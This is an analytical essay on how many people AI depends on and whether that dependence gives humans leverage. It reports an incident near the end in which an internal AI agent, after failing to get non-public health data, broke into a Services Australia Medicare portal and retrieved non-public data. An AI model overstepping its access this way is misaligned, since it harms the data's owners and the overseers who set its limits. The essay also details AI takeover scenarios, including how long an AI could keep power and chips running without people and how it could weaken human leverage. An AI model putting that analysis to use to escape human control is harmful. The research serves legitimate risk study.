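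It is hard to find out how many people do this. Oligarch Watch's *Imported talent, local pollution*, an article in a campaigning newsletter, found that the pension plan of the xAI affiliate that manages Colossus 1 had 44 members at the end of 2024. It also found 99 apparent employees online about a year later. A state senator who supports the project claimed about 300 employees and another 1,100 contractors, without offering evidence. Both sides have a reason to prefer their own number, but much of the gap comes from the contractors, many of whom are there for construction.

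Building a data centre takes far more people than running one. The US Chamber of Commerce, cited by Oligarch Watch, estimates that a typical large data centre needs 1,688 local workers during construction and 157 afterwards. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is expected to need 100 permanent staff for a million square feet. Sites that keep growing don't stay at such low numbers for long. In October 2026 SpaceX offered existing staff 20 per cent extra pay for six-week data centre assignments in Memphis or Southaven, according to EconoTimes' *Business Insider Reports SpaceX 20% Premium for Data Center Assignments* (2026).

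AI also needs people to install and repair its networks. At one point xAI planned to hire 80 to 120 people in Memphis just to work on fibre-optic cable. When a company trains a model, thousands of accelerators have to work as one machine, so one bad connection can hold them all up. Outside the building, data travels through cables along roads, on poles and across the sea floor. Anchors and fishing gear cause most of the 200 or so faults in undersea cables each year, and a few dozen specialised ships lay and mend these cables.

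Cruzes, a network engineer, describes how operators could automate much of network supervision. Sensors report the state of the network, AI agents decide what to change, and a simulated copy of the network tests the change before it takes effect. This system could send traffic around a broken cable, but a crew would still have to go out and repair it.

### Chips, lithography machines and quartz

A data-centre electrician in Memphis could soon learn to do the same job in Texas, but workers further up the supply chain are much harder to replace.

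TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI accelerators, including the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2. It employs more than 80,000 people, most of them in Taiwan. A wafer spends about three months in the factory and goes through more than a thousand steps. Vehicles on overhead rails carry it from one machine to the next, so the factory floor needs few people. Engineers and technicians install and repair the machines, adjust their settings and look for the causes of defects. They aim to raise the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work.

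An accelerator also needs fast memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the type it uses. Other factories then package the chips and assemble the servers.

The most advanced fabs use extreme ultraviolet lithography, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines. In each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light. Only the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct the light onto the wafer. ASML has more than 40,000 employees and thousands of suppliers. It ships a few dozen of these machines a year, too few to justify an automated assembly line, and its engineers install and maintain them at customers' fabs.

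The purest quartz comes from an even smaller area. Manufacturers melt silicon for chips in quartz bowls called crucibles, and impurities in the bowl would get into the silicon. Two companies supply most of this quartz from mines around Spruce Pine, a town of about 2,000 people in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped both companies in September 2024. They were producing again within weeks and crucible makers had stocks, so the shutdown hardly affected the chip industry. There are other deposits, and factories can make synthetic quartz at a higher price. When supply is concentrated, a supplier is hard to replace quickly, but an interruption doesn't necessarily stop the industries that depend on it.

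All of these goods have to be transported. Finished chips are light and valuable enough to send by air, while transformers, copper and chemicals go by ship, train and lorry. Autopilots and automated cranes do some of the work, but people load, steer, refuel and repair almost all of the vehicles.

### What chip workers know

A fab also needs tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have learned by practice and never written down. In his debate with Cotra about self-sufficient AI, Lee says that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the fabs going again.

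Chipmakers' behavior suggests that he is right about the knowledge, if not about the decades. When Intel moves a manufacturing process to a new fab, it follows a policy called "Copy Exactly!" and duplicates the original's equipment and settings, down to the length of pipes. It does this because its engineers don't fully understand what makes the first fab work, so they can't tell in advance which small difference will spoil the chips.

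Taiwan got its own start in chipmaking this way. In 1976 a government institute licensed chip technology from the American company RCA, and under the deal a few dozen Taiwanese engineers trained at RCA's plants in the United States. The fab they set up at home soon had better yields than RCA's, and people from that project later helped found TSMC.

The transfer now runs in the other direction. TSMC announced a fab in Arizona in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. It sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more of training. In 2023 it postponed the opening to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the specialised equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Unions objected, and the company also had trouble with permits and costs, so a lack of know-how doesn't explain the whole delay. The fab began volume production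 in late 2024, with yields about as good as in Taiwan. A TSMC fab in Kumamoto, Japan, went from announcement to production in just over three years, but it makes older, simpler chips in a region that already had a semiconductor industry.

In each of these cases, people who already had the knowledge brought it with them, and the transfer took years rather than decades. Lee's thought experiment takes away all the teachers, so these cases are weak evidence of how long an AI would need to work everything out by itself. They are better evidence about a takeover in which people go on working, since an AI could then have the experts train their replacements.

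Cotra has two replies to Lee. Companies would make money by automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs, so they may already have trained AIs on the workers' knowledge by the time it matters. A very intelligent AI might also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. AI Impacts stresses the difference between physical ability and skill. Most people have hands capable of skilled work, but they still have to learn a trade. Similarly, an AI with excellent robots would have to practise making chips to be sure that it could make them unaided. Lee concedes that he doesn't know the semiconductor industry well enough to have a strong view.

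### How many people this adds up to

The table sets out the layers with rough headcounts for the mid-2020s.

| Layer | People | How concentrated | What machines already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 400,000 in the US power industry | Thousands of utilities, few makers of large turbines | Control and balancing |
| Cooling and water | Mostly part of site staff | Many suppliers | Setting pumps and fans |
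| Server repair | About 100 to 1,400 at a large site, depending on who counts | Spread over many sites | Monitoring |
| Networks | No reliable total | Many operators, few cable ships | Rerouting traffic |
| Chip fabrication | More than 80,000 at TSMC | One firm for most accelerators, three for their memory | Moving and processing wafers |
| Lithography | More than 40,000 at ASML, besides suppliers | One firm for the most advanced machines | Little of the assembly |
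| High-purity quartz | Probably hundreds | Two companies in one district | Digging and sorting |
| Transport | About 1.9 million merchant seafarers, besides drivers, pilots and dockers | Spread across the world | Some steering and loading |

Adding up these headcounts would not give the number of people AI needs. Most seafarers carry grain, oil and clothes, and TSMC makes phone chips as well as accelerators. The table also leaves out the wider economy that supplies every layer, including the people who make tyres for mining trucks, valves for chemical plants and gloves for technicians. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from everything else.

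Jobs can be sorted into three groups. Some are inside the AI production stack, such as running a fab or a power station. Others are upstream of it, such as making steel for transformers. The rest, including most jobs in shops, schools and restaurants, exist only because people consume things.

Economists have a standard method for finding the upstream jobs. Call AI companies' yearly purchases from each industry *d*, and let *A* be a table of what every industry buys from every other to produce a dollar's worth of output. To supply *d*, industries must buy *Ad* from one another. Their suppliers must in turn buy *A*²*d*, and so on. The total output needed is

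*x* = *d* + *Ad* + *A*²*d* + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's part of *x* by its workers per dollar of output, and adding up the results, gives the number of jobs. Standard tables count new machines and buildings as investment, not as purchases of this kind, so anyone using them for AI has to add those separately. For chips, that would be a large addition.

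Jobs that serve consumers are hard to classify because AI doesn't need things like bread, but the ASML engineers it relies on do. As long as people do the work, AI also depends on whoever feeds, houses and treats them. Suppose every 100 workers in the stack and upstream of it need 50 others to support them. Automating those 100 jobs would then end AI's need for 150 people, so its dependence could shrink faster than a count of automated jobs suggests.

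Even without a full count, Colossus 2 gives some sense of how much human work AI needs. The world economy produces about $32,000 a year per worker. At that rate, the site's $35.8 billion cost represents 1.1 million years of work. If the owner had to replace everything every five years, Colossus 2 would require the work of about 220,000 people at any one time, nearly all of them away from the site. This estimate is crude. Much of the price of an Nvidia chip is profit, and the people who make it produce more than the average worker, so the estimate is too high in those respects. It also leaves out fuel and the site's own staff, which makes it too low.

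Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States alone to use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, as much as 16 to 24 sites like Colossus 2. By the same method, they would need the work of roughly 3.5 to 5.5 million people.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. That is several times higher than the estimate based on Colossus 2, but not unreasonable. The Colossus 2 calculation assumes that AI's share of the world's work is proportional to its cost, but much of the infrastructure can't shrink in proportion. Gaffney reports that data centres of all kinds use 4 to 5 per cent of US electricity, but 5 per cent of the country's line workers couldn't keep its grid running, because the lines would be just as long. A mine or chemical plant that sold only to AI companies would also need a minimum crew.

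Lee, who disagrees with Cotra about much else, also suggested tens of millions of people, for a future society in which an AI gave the orders. He then said he didn't really know whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He thinks it is large because the work is spread across many places. If AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

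Neither of them claims to have measured anything. Cotra wants somebody to map the whole stack and work out how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain a population of millions of AIs. Until someone does, her estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Two errors would distort the estimate of what AI needs from people much more. One is to treat the whole economy as necessary, which implies that AI depends on all of the world's 3.6 billion or so workers, and that machines would have to learn everything from hairdressing to primary teaching before AI could do without us. This makes the dependence look far more secure than it is.

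The opposite error is to count only data-centre staff and leave out the fabs, turbine factories and mines, which would still need people even if a good robot did the repairs at data centres. Even if every American AI site had as many people, including builders, for its size as the senator claimed for Colossus 1, 30 gigawatts of capacity would employ fewer than 100,000. A reader who saw only that figure might think the robot could replace nearly everyone AI needs.

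A total can also mislead because it gives every worker the same weight. Cotra asks both how many people AI needs and how many could drop dead today without affecting the AIs, and the second number depends on which people they are. Most of the world's workers could stop tomorrow without shutting down a server in Memphis, as long as the right few million kept working. But if a few thousand engineers in Taiwan and the Netherlands stopped, the supply of new accelerators would soon be disrupted, even if everyone else stayed on the job.

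## Estimating how long AI would run without people

If everybody stopped work at once, most AI data centres would lose their electricity within hours or days. A few might keep it for months, and the chips would last for years. Most of these estimates come from engineers' work on zombie scenarios, pandemics or accounting rather than AI, so the figures are rough. But hours and years are so far apart that it is fairly clear the electricity would fail before the chips.

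### Why killing everyone might be suicide

All human work would stop if an AI killed everyone. Jeffrey Heninger, in a May 2023 post for AI Impacts, calls this suicide for the AI. He argues that with nobody to run the grid or replace its chips, the AI would have to do all of this work itself, and that it couldn't be confident of doing so without trying first. An AI with long-term goals would therefore risk them if it killed everyone before it had practised.

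Heninger thinks people would notice an AI secretly practising chipmaking or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. He adds that people might even ask an AI to show that it could rebuild itself, which he calls an obviously dangerous request. But an AI wouldn't need secrecy if its owners were paying for the practice. Companies want machines that can repair servers and run fabs, so they would see an AI that learned these skills on the job as a good product.

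Some readers rejected the scenario itself. One commented on the forum copy of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is transformative AI), that an AI able to kill everyone instantly would already have secured its independence. This assumes that killing people is about as hard as replacing them. Killing them may be much easier, since releasing a disease takes a laboratory and some accomplices, whereas replacing people means doing every job from quartz mining to power-line repair. Another reader imagines an AI that can kill people but not replace them. It seizes computers, communications and power, with dire results for humanity, and later finds that it needs maintenance that nobody is left to do.

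Heninger doesn't rule out that an AI would kill the people it needs to keep running, and compares this to murder-suicide. Even a careful AI's reason to hold back would last only until it could replace them.

### RAND's four conditions

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction with an engineer and a mathematician. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove it wrong. They concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it adopted that goal, gained control of physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep running without people to support it. The team thought it plausible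 that somebody could create such an AI, perhaps by accident. AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, according to the RAND report as described in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

A collapse would leave survivors, so the AI would have to keep running on its own long enough to find them. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

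How long that is depends on the weapon. Vermeer's team thought that greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make Earth uninhabitable, but the chemical industry would have to keep working for some time to produce the few hundred megatons needed. A disease would act faster, but the AI would begin to lose its workers well before the last of them died. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025), in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, warn that illness, quarantine and fear could keep so many people at home that failures would spread from one vital industry to the next. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, for example, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12 per cent, largely because people were afraid of infection.

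Critics of the RAND study reply that controlling a population doesn't require killing all of it. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that won control in a similar way could take its time over everything else, including human extinction. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the study reassuring about takeover, but an AI that later caused extinction would still have to run without people.

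### A dispute about how long the grid would last

In one online argument, a commenter said that an AI couldn't just kill all the humans, because the electricity would fail soon afterwards and the AI would shut off. An opponent replied that the infrastructure would last quite a while, especially with no people drawing power from it. Solar panels and RTGs (small generators that turn the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity) would need no attention, the opponent argued, and nuclear and hydroelectric stations could run by themselves for weeks or months. AIs could also stockpile energy in advance, take over internet-connected equipment and shut down most of the grid in an orderly way to save the rest. They would need only one working site to rebuild from. The commenter replied that "soon" had meant days or weeks, and accepted that months were plausible too.

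They still disagreed about what the AI could do in that time. The commenter thought it would need at least a data centre, a power station, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. Even with 10,000 existing robots, the commenter expected it to struggle to survive for more than a few years and make new chips. The opponent answered that the AI would inherit the world's existing chips and might not need to make any for decades.

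Radioisotope thermoelectric generators (RTGs) can be left out of this estimate because they produce too little power. The one on NASA's Perseverance rover produced about 110 watts when new, and a single H100 chip can draw 700 watts. The other claims need checking against what engineers have written.

### Power with nobody at the controls

A data centre that loses its grid connection can run on its diesel generators. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires them to store enough fuel for at least 12 hours, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical, and many keep enough for a day or two. An AI that switched off 90% of its chips could make 12 hours of fuel last a little under five days. The engines also limit the running time. The generator maker Cummins notes that the international standard limits standby generators to 200 running hours a year. An AI could ignore that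 rule, but diesel engines need fresh oil every few hundred hours.

Batteries add little time. The 720 Megapacks at Colossus 2 store roughly 4 megawatt-hours each, enough together to run the site at full load for a little over two hours.

The grid could fail before the diesel ran out, because human operators have to keep supply and demand in balance. When a winter storm hit Texas in February 2021, people turned up their heating just as the cold was disabling power plants. Operators had to disconnect customers to reduce demand (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). If they hadn't, the whole grid could have failed.

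The most detailed estimate for an abandoned grid dates from 2004, when a reader of the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope had just seen the film *Dawn of the Dead*. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, SDStaff Una, the pen name of an engineer who had spent months in power-station control rooms, goes through the plants by type:

- Coal plants need a response to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Many would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours.
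- Gas turbines can run unattended for days, but most pipelines would keep their pressure for only one to three days.
- Nuclear plants might last a few days to a week.
- Most hydroelectric plants would last days or weeks.

The grid as a whole would fail sooner than its longest-running plants. Una expected scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, and within 24 hours a loss of power across most of the United States and Canada, except in a few areas near dams. In the blackout of August 2003, failures shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even though people were working hard to contain them.

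RMI, a research group that promotes clean energy, also estimates that American fuel-burning plants would run for 24 hours or less without people. By contrast, it says that microgrids, which are small local networks of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, need little human control. The group has an interest in that conclusion, but the utility Nova Scotia Power similarly says in *You Asked, We Answer* (2021) that its wind turbines would keep turning by themselves. They would break down over time without maintenance, and some of the equipment that connects them to the grid needs manual intervention.

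The commenter's estimate of "days or weeks" was, if anything, too long for the grid as a whole. The opponent was roughly right about dams but overestimated how long reactors would run unattended.

### Power with an AI at the controls

These estimates all assume that nothing replaces the grid's operators, but operating the grid is the part of the work an AI could most easily take over. During the 2020 pandemic, about 80 per cent of the 750 full-time staff at PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, worked from home, according to Electricity Forum's *America’s Electricity is Safe From the Coronavirus—for Now*. PJM still kept a skeleton crew in its control centres at all times, but those people work with screens, phones and switches, and an AI with access to their systems could do much of their work.

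Una also considers a slower disaster, in which the operators have time to prepare. They cut power to whole districts, disable non-critical alarms that might shut plants down, and split the grid into islands so that one failed plant can't cause neighbouring plants to fail. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more before refuelling. Coal plants stocked enough coal for 45 to 60 days, and could make it last six months or more at reduced output.

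An AI could copy the plan but wouldn't get all of the same results, because the plants still have staff in Una's slow disaster. At coal plants, drivers in bulldozers push coal from the yard onto a conveyor. Without them, a plant has only the coal already in its bunkers, which lasts about a day at full output. Many reactor controls are physical switches that software can't operate remotely, and Canadian reactors need fresh fuel almost every day. An AI that could run the pipelines would probably have gas for more than three days, until a compressor or a processing plant broke down.

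Dams are the best prospect because they hold weeks or months of water, rain refills them, and utilities already operate many of them remotely. American dams produce about 27 gigawatts on average, which would roughly cover the 20 to 30 gigawatts that the country's AI data centres may use by late 2027. But much of that electricity comes from the Pacific Northwest, while many of the data centres are in Virginia and Texas, and without line crews each storm would cut more of the wires in between. A data centre close to a dam, like Google's at The Dalles in Oregon, would have a much better chance of continuing to run than Colossus 2.

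Unlike a person who dies, an AI that loses power could also be restarted, because the file that holds the model can last for years on an unpowered drive. If another copy of the AI were still running elsewhere, it could restart the site using a machine able to travel there and throw a switch.

### Cooling

Cooling also needs power. If the pumps stop, the chips in a densely packed rack overheat within minutes, but they automatically slow down and then switch off, so a cooling failure doesn't necessarily destroy them.

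If the power stayed on, a cooling system would probably run for months before failures began to accumulate. Seals leak, filters clog, and bacteria grow in the water. Cooling towers like those at Colossus 1 would have to stop soon after their water supply did, but the chillers at Colossus 2 could keep running. Cooling also gets easier as chips shut down. If half the chips are off, many of the pumps and fans can serve as spares.

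The table combines the layers. The middle column assumes an AI can operate anything connected to a network but has no robots. This column is more of a guess than the one before it.

| Layer | Nothing at the controls | AI at the controls, no robots | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel backup | 12 hours to a few days | A few days to weeks, with most chips off | Fuel, then engine wear |
| Coal plants | 12–18 hours | One to three days at reduced output | Coal in the bunkers |
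| Gas plants | 1–3 days | Perhaps weeks | Pipeline pressure |
| Nuclear plants | Days to a week | Up to a year or so, if it can reach the controls | Fuel, or a fault that needs hands |
| Dams | Days or weeks | Months, perhaps years | A broken part or a fallen line |
| Solar and wind with batteries | Months to years | Months to years | Electronics, batteries, moving parts |
| Cooling, while it has power | Probably months | Longer, with idle pumps as spares | Leaks and clogged filters |
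| Chips, while they have power | Years | Years | Random faults, then age |

### Five years or decades?

Heninger estimates that GPUs last five to seven years, while others think AI could keep running for decades without people. Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

Companies write off the cost of a chip over a set number of years. Amazon lengthened this period for its servers from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). The investor Michael Burry claims that big technology firms now make it too long and will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). SpaceDaily reports that he thinks AI chips realistically last two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six.

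Owners also retire chips that still work. In a data centre with a fixed supply of power, an old chip uses electricity that a new one would do more work with, so it can become uneconomic to run, as Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as the older A100 but does five times the work. Epoch AI instead measures how long after its release a chip design is still used to train some of the largest models. An AI that couldn't get new chips would run its old ones until they broke, so none of these figures would matter to it.

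The chips physically last longer. Goedecke notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old accelerators at full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020. The best long-term record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. In its coolest part, more than 95 per cent of the GPUs survived three years. Six-year survival in that part ranged from over 90 per cent for the GPUs nearest the cold air to a little over 60 per cent for those furthest from it.

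No AI accelerator is old enough to show that any will last for decades, but the claim doesn't require most of them to last that long. If each chip has the same small chance of failing each year, half might fail within seven years and one in seven might still work after twenty.

### A fleet without replacements

Suppose a fleet loses a fraction *f* of its working chips every year and gets no new ones. After *t* years the share still working is

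*S*(*t*) = (1 − *f*)^*t*,

and the time until half have gone is ln 2 / −ln(1 − *f*).

Treating *f* as constant is reasonable for the middle of a chip's life. In *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied a working cluster of thousands of GPUs and found that the timing of serious failures was too random to predict. However, 64 per cent of later failures happened in the 5 per cent of machines they ranked as most at risk, so *f* should fall somewhat as the weak machines drop out. It should rise again near the end of the chips' lives, because hardware usually follows a bathtub curve, with extra failures early and late (*AIReSim*, 2026).

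The usual source for *f* is Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, 148 faulty GPUs and 72 faults in GPU memory interrupted the training, according to figures collected by Glenn Lockwood. These 220 faults amount to 1.34 per cent of the chips, or about 9 per cent over a year.

A newer record, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), covers a much smaller cluster. It lists ten GPU faults among 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 55 days, or about 13 per cent a year. With only ten events, the true rate could easily be half that or nearly double.

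Data from Titan suggest a lower failure rate. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 of Titan's GPUs in nearly seven years. Titan had about 18,700 GPUs at a time, so this is roughly 3 per cent a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 30 per cent because it assumes that Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. That average is hard to reconcile with *SSH-Net*'s figures. One possible explanation is that it covers only the GPUs that failed.

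IBM reported the highest rate of hardware failure, 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters (cited in *ReviveMoE*, 2026). If nobody repaired them, the clusters would lose 21 to 46 per cent of their machines in a year.

| *f* per year | Based on | Half gone after | Left after 5 years | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Titan's failures | 23 years | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 9% | Llama 3 | 7 years | 62% | 39% | 15% |
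| 13% | Lablup | 5 years | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 30% | *GATE* | 2 years | 17% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 46% | IBM's upper figure, no repairs | 1 year | 5% | 0.2% | Almost none |

Which row of the table applies depends mainly on whether the AI has robots that can do repairs. The Llama 3 and Lablup figures count faults, not dead chips. Lablup gives a reset, a reboot or a restart as the standard remedy for each of its ten GPU faults, and software can do all three. If those remedies worked, the cluster may not have permanently lost a single chip. IBM's figure covers hardware in general, and many of those failures needed a repair by the manufacturer. A machine with a dead power supply may hold eight working GPUs, but using them would mean physically moving them to another machine. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of around 2,000 accelerators whose software came to handle more and more hardware problems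 automatically, but the time it took to fix a broken machine still depended mostly on when outside technicians could service it. So an AI without robots would be somewhere in the lower rows of the table, and one with a few competent robots and a warehouse of dead servers to strip for parts would be nearer the top.

Failures also do less harm to an AI that is only running than to one in training, where a single fault can hold up all the chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cope with failures. A finished model can run on small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working.

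Even in the table's worst case, a lot of computing power would remain. If Colossus 2 lost 46 per cent of its chips a year, it would still have the equivalent of about 2,300 H100s after ten years. At 9 per cent a year, it would have about 430,000.

The chips would lose electricity long before most of them failed. Una estimates that most of the grid would last only a day without people, and at a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, a fleet loses about one chip in 4,000 in that time.

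Better software could make up for lost chips. If the fleet loses a fraction *f* of its chips each year and software lets each remaining chip do a fraction *g* more useful work, total output changes by a factor of (1 − *f*)(1 + *g*) a year. Output holds steady when *g* = *f*/(1 − *f*), so software has to improve by about 10 per cent a year if annual losses are 9 per cent, and by 85 per cent if they are 46 per cent. In recent years, the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by half or more each year, so even the higher target isn't absurd. But researchers made those gains while their supply of chips was growing fast, and an AI would have to run both itself and its experiments on a shrinking fleet.

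In the online argument about the grid, one participant guessed that an AI capable of killing everyone would be only a few doublings of efficiency, and so weeks or months, from being able to build the robots it needed. Another replied that it would need enough robots to maintain the chip factories and their whole supply chain, including ultra-pure water, unless it found a simpler way to make chips. Efficiency gains can delay that need for years, but data centres would still need power in the meantime.

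### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

In another online exchange on this point, one participant said that the robots and chips an AI would inherit depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months of its collapse. The participant thought it might then take at least 300 to 3,000 years before AIs could keep producing robots.

The other participant answered with a thought experiment. Everyone on Earth dies, but one AI survives, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and running on a single chip connected to a solar panel. It controls two robots remotely. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, they add another AI, and if one robot breaks, the other can repair it. Solar cells last thirty years, and GPUs reportedly last decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. Students have built robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make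 coffee and cook a meal under remote control. The participant asked what, given all this, would break within weeks or months.

The sceptic said that the generators would stop and that the AI would be without power within two weeks at most. But the story included a solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Its defender admitted that the electronics on many home solar systems switch the panels off when the grid fails. A good engineer could get round this with car batteries and wire, and so could the AI. Once the sceptic realised that the panel was independent of the grid, they conceded that such an AI could rebuild its supply chains, though "painfully and slowly".

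So the two people who seemed to disagree about whether AI can survive without industry mostly disagreed about where its power would come from. The story still depends on the robots being good enough for the work and on one chip being enough to run a mind like von Neumann's. It also includes too few solar panels. A 400-watt panel averages about 80 watts over a year, so an H100 at full power needs nine of them, plus batteries for the night. Many houses have that many panels on their roofs.

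At the same rate, Colossus 2 would need about 15 million panels. An AI that could run on a thousand chips would need around 9,000 panels. A small solar farm has that many, but the AI would have to use two robots to move its chips to the farm or lay a cable from it.

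## Judging whether being needed gives people power

Most data centres would lose their electricity within days if everyone stopped work, so people control something that AI needs. But this may not give them leverage. Long before the question came up about AI, sociologists and political theorists asked under what conditions being needed gives people power.

### Emerson's theory of power

The American sociologist Richard Emerson gave the classic answer. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling people powerful without saying over whom, since the same person may dominate one neighbour and give in to another. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

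*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A).

B depends more on A the more B wants something that A controls, and less the more easily B could get it elsewhere, allowing for what B would have to give up to do so. Emerson left it to experiments to find out exactly how these two factors combine.

Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally, so they take turns. Then a third child moves in and makes friends with the first child but not the second. The first child now has an alternative and the second doesn't, so he predicts that the first will slowly come to dominate, even if none of the children understands why.

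Dependence is usually mutual, so B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B. Emerson calls the difference between A's power and B's power a power advantage. If A and B depend on each other heavily and equally, neither has an advantage, but each can still influence the other a great deal.

In these terms, people's power over AI equals AI's dependence on people, which is high because AI has no other way to keep its power stations and chip factories running. People who raise the dependence objection usually leave out AI's power over people, which equals people's dependence on AI.

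Emerson was writing about people and groups, who want things. A threat to switch off an AI would change its behavior only if the AI believed the threat and cared about staying on. Cutting the power, however, would stop any AI that has no other supply, whatever it wants, because chips can't run without electricity.

Emerson also identified four ways in which an unequal relationship can become more equal. If AI is the weaker party, it could need less from people, for instance by running on fewer chips. It could find another source of what they provide, such as robots. People could start to want more of what AI offers. Or they could lose their alternatives to it, as they would if competing AIs acted together. The third change is already happening without any plot, because companies make money by selling AI services that people find useful.

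### When the ruled stop cooperating

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, had a similar view of governments. He argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers generate no power of their own and depend on the cooperation of the population and of institutions, including people with special skills. According to his *Social Power and Political Freedom*, a regime is near its end if its subjects withdraw their help and keep withholding it despite punishment.

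This sometimes happens quickly. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, declared himself chancellor of Germany. Members of the elected government called a general strike as they fled. Millions of people stopped work, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp gave up after four days.

The usual reply to Sharp is that subjects often can't coordinate. Each may be willing to stop work only if enough others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that small differences between people can greatly change how many take part. In a group of 100 power workers, the first might be willing to strike alone, the second once one person is on strike, the third once two are, and so on. All 100 would end up on strike. But if the second worker were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, only the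 first would strike, even though the other 98 were as willing as before.

Organisations can solve this problem by letting many people act as one. Emerson calls this coalition formation and reads Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call for it. According to Brian Martin's review *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Sharp thinks society can resist a ruler better when power lies with many groups in many places. Sharp has in mind groups that can each make a decision, so his view is consistent with the worry that the workers AI depends on are too scattered to organise. A technician in Memphis and a miner in Chile don't form such a group merely because the same AI needs them both.

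### Five tests for leverage

Emerson and Sharp's ideas suggest five tests that people would have to pass in order to use AI's dependence against it:

1. **They notice the problem.** Emerson treats power as a potential that shows only when somebody makes a demand. People who don't know that an AI is working against them have nothing to demand.
2. **They agree on it.** Enough of those who control the input must believe that there is a danger and that withholding the input is the right response.
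3. **They can withhold the input.** Somebody must be able to reach the switch, valve or factory and have the authority to shut it.
4. **They can bear the cost.** They must be able to do without what AI gives them, and put up with any retaliation, for longer than the AI can do without them.
5. **The AI can't replace them in time.** It must have no other workers, machines or computers to fall back on before the shutdown takes effect.

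Kapp's opponents passed all five tests. The Indian soldiers who mutinied in 1857 failed the second, because most soldiers in the East India Company's other two armies didn't join them.

Failing one test can be enough to lose. If people had an 80 per cent chance of passing each test, and the chances were independent, they would pass all five only about a third of the time. In practice the chances are linked. For example, an attack that everybody can see makes the danger easier to notice and to agree on.

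Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list similar factors that determine whether people can interrupt a dangerous AI process, and add that people must be able to locate the process, which may involve several AI systems in different organisations. They also point out that automatic limits can stop an AI before anyone understands what is wrong, much as a fuse cuts off a circuit. Such a limit partly gets round the first two tests if somebody agreed to install it beforehand and the AI can't disable it.

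### How long Australia took to find out

A 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows how long it can take to notice an intrusion. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public products, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

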